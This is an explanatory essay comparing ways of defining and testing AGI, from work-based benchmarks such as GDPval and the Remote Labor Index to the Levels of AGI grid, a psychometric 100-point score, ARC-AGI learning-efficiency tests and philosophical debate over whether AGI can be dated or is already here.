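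The GDPval team tested how much a full brief helps by cutting the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the right figures in the files. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. GDPval also excludes tasks that need communication between people, proprietary software or extensive tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge people gain from experience and find hard to write down. For example, a lawyer may know that one client panics at long emails or that a certain judge dislikes a certain argument. This knowledge affects the quality of the lawyer's work but isn't in any reference file.

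Agents' Last Exam covers the broadest range of fields but does not select them by economic importance. Its 122 current public tasks include 19 in health and medicine, two in law and one in the social sciences. The need for automatic checking also affects which tasks it includes. Sun and colleagues say they would reject a request to design a role-playing game because no program could check whether the result was right. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, which takes skill but is a different job.

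In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and *APEX-Agents* (2026), which uses tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. They expect progress on such tests to accompany real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that AI could take over a whole profession. Newer tests try to fill this gap. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) links assignments so that an agent can use what it learned in one to do the next. *READY or Not* (2026) focuses on whether a company can rely on an agent in daily operation, which most tests of finished work don't measure.

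None of these tests measures physical work. Even with perfect scores on all of them, a judge could not decide whether a system meets the Charter definition on its plain reading. Such scores could support a narrower claim about computer work, if everyone had agreed to it beforehand.

### Graders and costs

Evaluators need to agree for there to be a clear point at which AGI has been reached, but the experts grading GDPval agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. Some of them disagreed in good faith about style and layout, which are part of the quality of professional work. The grading was also not perfectly blind, since Claude's results often used the first person and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes mentioned its own name. An expert with a strong opinion about a company could have guessed which result came from its model and marked it down.

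The Remote Labor Index has a much higher agreement rate, 94.4 percent, but agents failed nearly every project at launch, and two evaluators who each rejected 97 percent of projects at random would agree about 94 percent of the time. The high rate is therefore weak evidence that evaluators would agree about work that isn't obviously bad. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex, which is also when a developer would be most likely to claim success.

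Good grading is expensive as well. OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each of the 220 public tasks, and each comparison took more than an hour. That is about 2,000 hours of expert time per model, or roughly a year's full-time work for one person. A large company or a funded independent panel could afford this, but few outsiders could repeat the test whenever a developer released a model. OpenAI trained a model to imitate the graders, and its judgments matched theirs 66 percent of the time, only five points below the experts' rate of agreement with each other. The automatic checker for the Remote Labor Index also ranked models in nearly the right order, but its estimates for the newest models were more than double the correct values, so it would be unsuitable for a contract that depended on a fixed pass rate.

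Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools, memory and number of attempts. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in five harnesses and got pass rates from 19.1 to 24.0 percent. Snorkel AI lists results for MBABench 2.0, which has 101 spreadsheet tasks that involve building financial models. Astra passed 15.8 percent of them in OpenAI's Codex software and 7.9 percent in ChatGPT. A developer will want to use its best harness, while a customer might care more about the one that comes with the product. The parties would have to agree on the harness before the test, along with how much money and time the system may use. The Center for AI Safety set a limit of $150 per project for Fable 5, not far below the $200 that the typical project had originally cost.

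### Ability and use

One could reasonably skip the tests and look at whether employers and clients are replacing people with AI. A firm that pays for a system and stops paying for a worker has more at stake than a grader does. Such evidence is close to what Aguilera Briones found missing from the economic definitions of AGI. But replacement can understate or overstate what AI can do. A hospital may avoid a capable system because nobody has settled who is liable for its mistakes. A company may replace its translators with a system that does worse work, because it is cheap and customers tolerate it.

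Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval partly because evidence of use arrives late. They point out that electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because firms had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. Sun and colleagues also observe that AI has done very well on tests without much visible effect on the economy, but they mainly blame the tests for leaving out long, realistic work. Both explanations could be true, but if the tests are the main problem, economic change should follow fairly soon after systems pass better ones. If habits and rules are the main problem, a system could pass every test and still take many years to affect economic statistics.

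Freelance work should show AI's effects early, because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.3 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who would get hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

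A judge couldn't take the 7 percent as the share of work that AI now does better than people. Some clients probably wrote their own product descriptions with a chatbot and accepted a worse result. Others may have hired one freelancer who used AI instead of two who didn't. General economic conditions also changed over those five years and may have affected some kinds of work more than others. The figure does show that AI can affect a market well before it can complete most of the projects in it. In early 2026, the best agents still failed more than 95 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, although that test includes a lot of design and video work, which may differ from the work where demand fell.

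AI also creates demand. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, and that clients were combining skills in new ways. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its products create work. If the finding is right, a count of lost jobs would miss part of AI's effect on work, and a test built from last year's projects would leave out the new kinds of project.

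## Definitions that test abilities instead of work

Tests of paid work don't separate ability from other factors, such as what clients want and how much they will pay. Some researchers would rather define AGI by what a system can do or how efficiently it learns. Their definitions don't need wage statistics, but somebody still has to choose the abilities, set the pass mark and decide which people the system must match.

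### A grid of levels

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind has proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term AGI, is one of the paper's eight authors. The examples in the table come from the paper and date from around the end of 2023.

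| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | Top 10 percent of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | Top 1 percent of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
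| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None yet |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" because they judged them Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

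Morris and colleagues consider "Competent AGI" the best match for most earlier definitions. On that reading, a system is AGI when it does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. They match OpenAI's Charter definition to "Virtuoso AGI", which is two levels higher and requires performance on par with the top 1 percent of skilled adults, although the Charter doesn't mention that threshold. If both matches are right, a system could be AGI by most earlier definitions and still fall well short of what OpenAI set out to build.

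The grid has several advantages for anyone judging whether AGI has been reached. Morris and colleagues count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so a hospital's worries about liability wouldn't delay the judgment. They rate autonomy separately, because people may choose to keep a very capable system under close supervision. They also associate Expert AGI with job displacement and expect the most extreme risks at Virtuoso level and above, so a government could write different rules for different levels.

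However, the grid does not come with a test. Morris and colleagues deliberately left open which tasks to include and how many a system must pass. In the main text, they say testers can assume a system has reached a level if it passes the majority of the tasks, but in a footnote they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage". A system that matched the median skilled adult on 700 of 1,000 tasks would be Competent AGI under a majority rule but only Emerging AGI under a 90 percent rule.

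They also say that a critic can show a system is not AGI at a given level by finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The system in the example fails 300 tasks, so it could qualify under the majority rule, and a critic could still disqualify it under this one. Current systems have very uneven capabilities, so this conflict is likely in practice.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the grid treats every system as either narrow or general, and they suggest five degrees of generality instead. This would help to describe a system that handles law and programming but not music. Someone would still have to decide which degree counts as AGI.

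The comparison group can also change when others borrow the definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as Competent AGI but describes it as median human level on most cognitive tasks. Omitting the word "skilled" greatly lowers the standard for tasks such as calculus and contract law, which the median adult can't do.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a number instead of a grid. It counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index. The definition is harder to dismiss than one from a single company because he and his 32 co-authors hold such varied views. The co-authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Google's former chief executive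 Eric Schmidt.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Hendrycks's team adapted ten broad abilities for AI and gave each one 10 points. They count a system as AGI if it gets all 100 points.

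| Ability | Example of what it involves | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list and reversing it | 2 | 4 |
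| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, comparing musical notes | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying text quickly, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

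In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can score a newer model, because the framework describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, and people can grade the answers by hand. The lack of fixed questions also makes it harder for a developer to raise its score by training on them. But Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that graders may give different scores. A contract that depended on the score would therefore have to specify whose grade counted, in case one grader gave a system 100 and another gave it 97.

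The pass mark is higher than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 points means mastery of everything tested, not just a college education. Their sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and a calculus integral, and few graduates could answer all three. A system that exactly matched a typical graduate would therefore be as capable as a "well-educated adult" in the ordinary sense, but would probably score below 100.

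The best reason to use this score is that it covers simple abilities people take for granted. An employer wouldn't normally test whether an accountant can remember yesterday's conversation, because people who are good at accounting can nearly always do that. GPT-5, however, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The score also doesn't depend on prices. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that make human labour economically obsolete.

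A critic can object that tests designed for people may measure something different in a machine. Aguilera Briones notes that a century of human testing shows that examiners can repeat the procedure, but not that a score means the same thing for an AI system. GPT-5's uneven profile supports this objection. If strengths and weaknesses don't go together in machines as they do in people, a machine might also have a serious weakness that human tests don't cover because people don't have it.

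Researchers also disagree about workarounds. Developers can make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it a very long input, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that long inputs won't be enough for work that builds on days or weeks of experience. Morris and colleagues would judge only what a system can do, not how it does it. Under their principle, a model that correctly answers a question on Monday from notes it saved on Friday arguably has memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues might consider the notes only a workaround.

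### Weights and averages

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 points each, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40 equally, GPT-5 would score 74 instead of 57. If the three kinds of memory got 20 points each instead, it would score 44. The weights within each ability are also debatable. For example, planning and skill with a mouse pointer are each worth one point out of 100.

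A high total can also hide a complete failure in one ability. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90, although Hendrycks and colleagues say it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different average to deal with this. With n abilities and scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

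M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and a strength can fully make up for a weakness. As p falls, weak abilities pull the result down more. The formula gives the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Kind of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
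| Ordinary (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway to geometric (p = 0.5) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined measure | 7% | 24% |

Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give. His geometric mean of 16 percent is a bigger problem. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 has at least one zero, so its mean should be zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a very small positive number, and the published result is consistent with a value of one millionth of full marks. With one hundredth instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 39 percent. The combined measure also depends partly on this arbitrary choice.

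Stricter averages are also very sensitive to small improvements in the weakest ability. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 30 percent of full marks, its ordinary average would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to roughly 55 percent. Fourati argues that his measure is more realistic because GPT-5's 24 percent is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test on which GPT-5 Pro scored about 18 percent. This is weak evidence because a few scores from unrelated tests can easily match by chance.

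However, the choice of average doesn't affect which systems reach 100 percent, because every average in the table equals 100 only when all ten abilities do. The choice matters for claims about progress, such as Brockman's statement that OpenAI was about 80 percent of the way to AGI, and for any pass mark below 100. Parties to a contract would probably want a lower pass mark, because otherwise a system with full marks for everything except keeping a musical beat, which is worth one point, would score 99 and wouldn't be AGI.

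A simpler rule would require a minimum score, such as 80 percent, for every ability. Fourati rejects using only the lowest score because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. That is a drawback for measuring progress, but not for deciding whether a system has passed.

### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that measuring skill alone is a mistake, because a developer can often make a system good at a fixed task by giving it enough training data. Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which depends on how much experience a system needs to become good at something new, given what it already knew and how unfamiliar the task is. If two people end up equally good at a new card game, one after three rounds and the other after 300, the first learned it far more efficiently.

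Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs tests and competitions based on this idea. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. Its first test, ARC-AGI-1, used puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format, but its puzzles are harder and take people about five minutes each.

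ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to find out what the controls do and how to win. The designers used only basic ideas such as objects, shapes, simple physics and the fact that some things pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

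The fewer actions a system takes compared with people, the higher it scores. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a study of the test, describes the penalty for extra actions as quadratic. If people need 20 actions to finish a level and a system needs 40, the system gets about a quarter of the marks. A system beats ARC-AGI-3 if it is at least as efficient as people, on average, across private games it has never seen. When the foundation released the test, people could solve every game, and the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent.

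The best argument for this approach is that it tests the ability to learn, which examples of finished work can miss. A new employee can usually work out how to use a company's unusual software without a manual. A system trained on a million spreadsheets may do excellent work with spreadsheets and still be unable to do this. A test of learning would show the difference without anyone having to list every job in the economy.

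ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency only in actions. A system may reason for hours and use any number of tools between moves without lowering its score. The foundation calls this an "opinionated decision" and argues that counting actions penalises blind trial and error and allows a direct comparison with people. However, the measure leaves out expense. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI tests, found that some systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency. Some of them could therefore match people on ARC-AGI-3 only at enormous expense.

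Researchers also disagree about what the games test. The foundation wanted the difficulty to come from reasoning, not perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning. If so, a better way of showing the grid to a model could raise its score without making it a better learner.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's paper in the form of a dialogue, accepts learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but not as the whole of it. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) uses the ARC-AGI tests to diagnose particular strengths and weaknesses in reasoning, not to define reasoning. Aguilera Briones reports the worry that the tests measure a talent for one class of puzzle. Defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them lacks something that people have.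 That is a good argument for taking failure seriously, but it is less useful for judging what success would prove.

### After a system passes

Even a very high ARC-AGI score may not show that a system learns efficiently. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like those in the public set, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions, repeating this millions of times. The private puzzles will then be familiar to the model. The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the number 3 as green while solving a puzzle. ARC-AGI puzzles do use green for 3, but nobody had told the model that. A judge can't tell how much a system learned on the spot without knowing what was in its training data, and usually only the developer knows that.

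The foundation responded by designing new tests. It says it wants to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and it calls this gap a moving target by definition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's competition, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". AI will score low on a new test if its designers looked for tasks that are hard for AI. A score below 1 percent therefore shows that such tasks still exist, but not that AI is only 1 percent of the way to AGI.

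Passing an ARC-AGI test also does not show that a system is AGI, despite the test's name. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent in another, and the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. That position is consistent with its earlier definition of AGI as the ability to learn "any skill a human can", because a collection of small games covers only a few human skills. However, the foundation has named no score that would lead it to say a system is AGI.

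One interpretation is that the series would end when designers could no longer find a task that people learn easily and AI doesn't. That would be a poor basis for a contract. The designers might fail to find such a task because none existed, or because they had run out of money or ideas, and their search would have no definite end date. The "living benchmark" proposed by Morris and colleagues, to which testers would keep adding tasks, has the same problem. The score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues at least has a fixed maximum, although graders may disagree about whether a system has reached it.

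### Comparing the definitions

Aguilera Briones applies the same procedure to these three approaches, to OpenAI's work-based definition and to two other positions. One of those two covers claims that a system is AGI because it outperforms people on some set of cognitive tasks. The other is the sceptical position of people who reject any single threshold because they think that defining intelligence involves choosing which abilities matter. The first five columns of marks show how well each position would help independent judges settle a public dispute, so a low mark there doesn't mean that the position misdescribes intelligence.

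| Position | Can be tested | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear comparison class | Stable over time | Is the strong claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Can be |
| Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
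| Psychometric (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Sceptical | Low | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | Declines to say |

A definition gets a high mark for autonomy if it clearly states whether a system must be autonomous, even if it doesn't require autonomy. No definition gets high marks on every criterion, and Aguilera Briones doesn't add the marks up. Some of the marks are open to question. For example, the psychometric definition gets a high mark for testability because of its long history in human testing, but Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect graders to produce different scores.

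The claim in the last column, which Aguilera Briones wrote to represent a common argument, is that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that the claim could succeed only under the performance definition, and only if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. The psychometric definition also refers to a well-educated adult but requires parity across all ten abilities, which GPT-5 didn't have. Levels of AGI rated the systems it assessed as Emerging. The claim sounds strong because it combines the psychometric definition's demanding comparison with the performance definition's easier requirement.

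The evidence for the learning-efficiency verdict is less direct. Aguilera Briones relies on the 2025 ARC Prize winner, which solved 24 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, that entry used a small model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), so its score is weak evidence about the best commercial systems. But Fourati's figure of about 18 percent for GPT-5 Pro supports the same verdict for that year.

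There was too little evidence about AI replacing workers to judge whether the economic definition of AGI had been met. The Remote Labor Index now makes it more likely that the systems of 2025 didn't meet it, but it can't settle the question for the whole economy or for the systems of late 2026.

Supporters of the strong claim can reply that the stricter definitions set the wrong standard. They may ask why a system that does most of what an educated adult gets paid for should also have to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Aguilera Briones considers this a legitimate argument for preferring one definition, but wants its supporters to make it openly and disclose what they would gain from the verdict.

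Aguilera Briones chose the cases and assigned the marks alone, and calls the result a plausibility argument, not an empirical validation. Regrouping the definitions did not remove the main disagreement, but Aguilera Briones devised that grouping too. The paper includes scoring rules so that others can repeat the exercise, ideally with definitions and claims they choose themselves.

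## Is there a moment to declare?

Even if everyone agreed on one definition of AGI, there might be no particular day when a system first met it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil. They say the first nuclear weapon was a real milestone because nobody could doubt the explosion and it soon changed the world, and that neither will be true of AGI. Brockman, who thinks AGI has arrived, has also said that there was no well-defined moment when it did.

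Narayanan and Kapoor argue directly for the first and third of the argument's three premises. The second generalizes their claim that no capability threshold has special significance.

1. AI systems have uneven capabilities, which reach human level at different times.
2. The term "AGI" has borderline cases, so no single improvement turns a system that clearly isn't AGI into one that clearly is.
3. AI's effects on the economy spread over decades, so they don't supply a date either.
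4. Therefore, anyone who gives a date for AGI has chosen it, not discovered it.

### Uneven progress

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much more competent version of o3, OpenAI's newest model when they wrote. It could beat anyone at chess by downloading a chess program, but it couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developer retrained it. It might satisfy some definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real tasks. They suspect people disagreed about o3 because they had different kinds of work in mind, and the gap between general ability and a useful product varies greatly from one kind to another.

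The first premise is true, but it doesn't rule out a date. A house has a completion date even though the roofers and the plumbers finish on different days. Suppose AI reaches human level in five abilities, one each in 2024, 2025, 2027, 2030 and 2036. If AGI requires three of the five, it arrives in 2027. If it requires four, it arrives in 2030, and if it requires all five, in 2036. Each rule gives one date, and the nine-year gap between the earliest and the latest comes entirely from the choice of rule.

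Parties who agree on a rule in advance can settle when AGI has been reached even if AI's abilities improve unevenly. But the clearest rule, that AI must match people at everything, may give a date of little practical use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform much of the economy long before then, so a contract that used this rule could take effect long after the changes it was meant to address.

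### Borderline cases

Vague terms can have clear cases. No particular millimetre makes a person tall, but someone who measures two metres is tall. Similarly, a person who said that AGI arrived with the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997 would be wrong on any common definition. Because the term is vague, a range of dates is defensible, and a judge can choose only within that range.

The law often sets usable cutoffs for vague categories. Most countries treat people as adults from their 18th birthday, although people mature gradually. This cutoff works because legislators fixed it in advance, official records show when people were born, maturity rises roughly with age, and people can't reach 18 sooner by practising.

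A threshold for AGI could be as fixed and public as the legal age of adulthood, but a developer can train a system for whatever test the threshold uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the main flaw in definitions based on test scores, because developers can raise the scores without making the system more useful. AGI also combines many abilities that people weigh differently, whereas age is a single number. The legal comparison answers the objection from vagueness well, but it doesn't provide a quantity that tracks AGI as well as age tracks maturity.

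### Slow effects

The third premise has historical support, since electricity and computers also spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor add that annual growth averaged less than 3 percent even during the Industrial Revolution.

Narayanan and Kapoor also read OpenAI's Charter definition as describing the world rather than a system. For example, they say that whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't and won't do. They call it a category error to test a system alone in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs. They conclude that people can judge only in hindsight whether a system was AGI.

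The appeal to slow diffusion is the weakest part of the argument against a date, because an invention can have a date even if its effects take decades. The Wright brothers first flew a powered aircraft in December 1903, long before airlines changed how people travelled. An AI capability may also have a date, although slow diffusion means that the date would be of little help to a government in predicting when jobs will disappear.

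The Charter's wording can also be read to mean that a system outperforms people if it would do better work when given the chance, just as a surgeon who moves abroad keeps her skill even if she has no licence there. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that testers can't imitate messy real work well enough to find out what a system would do. Tests built from finished freelance projects only partly address this objection.

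People can also set a date in hindsight, as a committee does when it decides months later when a recession began. But that is too late for a contract that requires payment within days.

A declaration of AGI can matter because people have agreed to act on it, even if the system did not change that day. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that a company's declaration would not be "an actionable event" and would have no implications for businesses or policymakers, which is too strong. When they wrote this, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still made rights depend on AGI.

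### AI research without people

A narrower change might be easier to date than AGI, such as the point at which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would speed up progress without limit, since research also needs computing power, money and sometimes real-world data. But they admit they could be wrong and want early warning systems for this kind of self-improvement. They treat it as separate from AGI because either could exist without the other.

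This change would be easier to judge in some ways. It concerns one kind of work at a few companies, which keep records of who ran which experiment. Nobody would have to weigh an hour of cleaning against an hour of legal work. A criterion might require a developer's systems to choose and run the experiments, train a successor, and show that it beats the old model on tests people had picked beforehand. People would only supply the computers and keep the ability to stop the process. The first cycle to meet this criterion would have a beginning and an end.

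AI would still approach that point gradually, since Narayanan and Kapoor say it was already automating a significant part of AI research in 2025. The last human contributions, such as approving a budget or choosing an aim, would be the hardest to classify. A developer that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could keep one employee to approve every step, and outsiders would need access to its records to see whether that employee did any real work. The criterion is more precise than AGI, but meeting it would not show that a system could do most jobs.

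### Would more evidence settle it?

The dispute over AGI may continue however capable systems become. The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave a reason to think so in 1956, when he proposed that some concepts are essentially contested. According to Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie meant concepts that lead to genuine but endless disputes that reason can't resolve. Art and social justice are common examples. Two people may know every fact about a tax and still disagree about whether it is just, because they value different things.

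Aguilera Briones finds several of the same features in the concept of intelligence. Calling something intelligent is partly praise, the concept has many parts, and new cases keep changing how people apply it. In 2023, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early model. Critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model could do but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, likewise finds that definitions of AGI contain incompatible values and assumptions.

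It is less certain that AGI is an essentially contested concept in Gallie's full sense. Aguilera Briones leaves some of Gallie's conditions unchecked, including whether the rival sides recognise a shared example of what they are arguing about. Pennanen writes that attempts to prove such concepts exist have arguably failed.

*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning materials released. Chemists found a better theory and dropped the word rather than continuing to argue about its definition. If Vallor is right, researchers could end the dispute over AGI by dropping the term and describing particular abilities instead.

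An institution can apply a concept even when people disagree about what it means. In 1928, a US customs court ruled that Constantin Brancusi's abstract sculpture *Bird in Space* was a work of art and therefore free of import duty. The ruling settled whether duty was owed, though people went on arguing about what art is. A contract could similarly settle whether AGI has been reached for its own purposes, provided both companies accepted the judge.

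### The case that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that AGI has already arrived. By their informal definition, a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes much of their reasoning and includes replies from philosophers.

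Their best argument is an appeal to consistency. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines in the same way. They say that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current language models provide. Their answers to common objections follow the same approach:

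- Models make things up, but people also have false memories and state them confidently.
- Models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed a single year.
- Models have no bodies, but people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio.
- Models wait for instructions, but so did the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked.

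The original contrast with chess programs also gives this view some support. A model that can discuss a contract, correct a program and explain a poem is general by comparison, even if it is bad at other things.

However, this view doesn't provide a date. Chen and colleagues accept that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" and rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Similarly, one can be sure that a man is bald without knowing which lost hair made him bald. If they are right, AGI arrived sometime in the past few years, but a company that declared it on this basis would still have to choose the date itself.

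### Which objections could evidence answer?

The replies to Chen and colleagues offer a partial test of Gallie's idea, because some concern facts about AI systems while others concern what intelligence is. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro raise several objections about the facts. They argue that AGI originally meant reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, which high test scores don't establish. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

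Better systems could weaken this objection. Marcus and his co-authors also complained that models struggled with long chains of reasoning and needed people to set up and correct their work. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games, have since risen sharply. That is relevant to the complaint that models handle novelty poorly, though it doesn't show that they have become reliable outside tests.

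The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises an objection that no test score could answer. In his reply on Daily Nous, he imagines an enormous table that lists a good response to every possible message. A machine that looked up its answers in the table would pass any written test without being intelligent. He argues that behaviour is therefore only evidence of intelligence, and that it is reasonable to give this evidence less weight when engineers built the machine to produce that behaviour.

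In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) sets a standard that is even harder to meet. He argues that a language model's known mechanism, predicting the next piece of text, already explains its behaviour, so nobody needs to infer intelligence as well. Establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism couldn't fully explain. But everything a computer does follows from its program and inputs, so it is hard to see what behaviour could meet this standard. Explaining behaviour by a mechanism also doesn't rule out intelligence, since a complete account of how neurons work wouldn't show that people lack it.

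*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the claim that AGI is here to functionalism, the philosophical theory that a mind is defined by what it does. People who reject functionalism can accept every test result and still deny that AGI is here.

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what people can do and then dismiss physical skills as an "anthropocentric bias". They could reply that moving a hand isn't a cognitive task, but planning movements and judging distances arguably use cognitive abilities. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the comment, treats human-level intelligence as such a tangle of abilities that AI has reached it in one sense but not in another.

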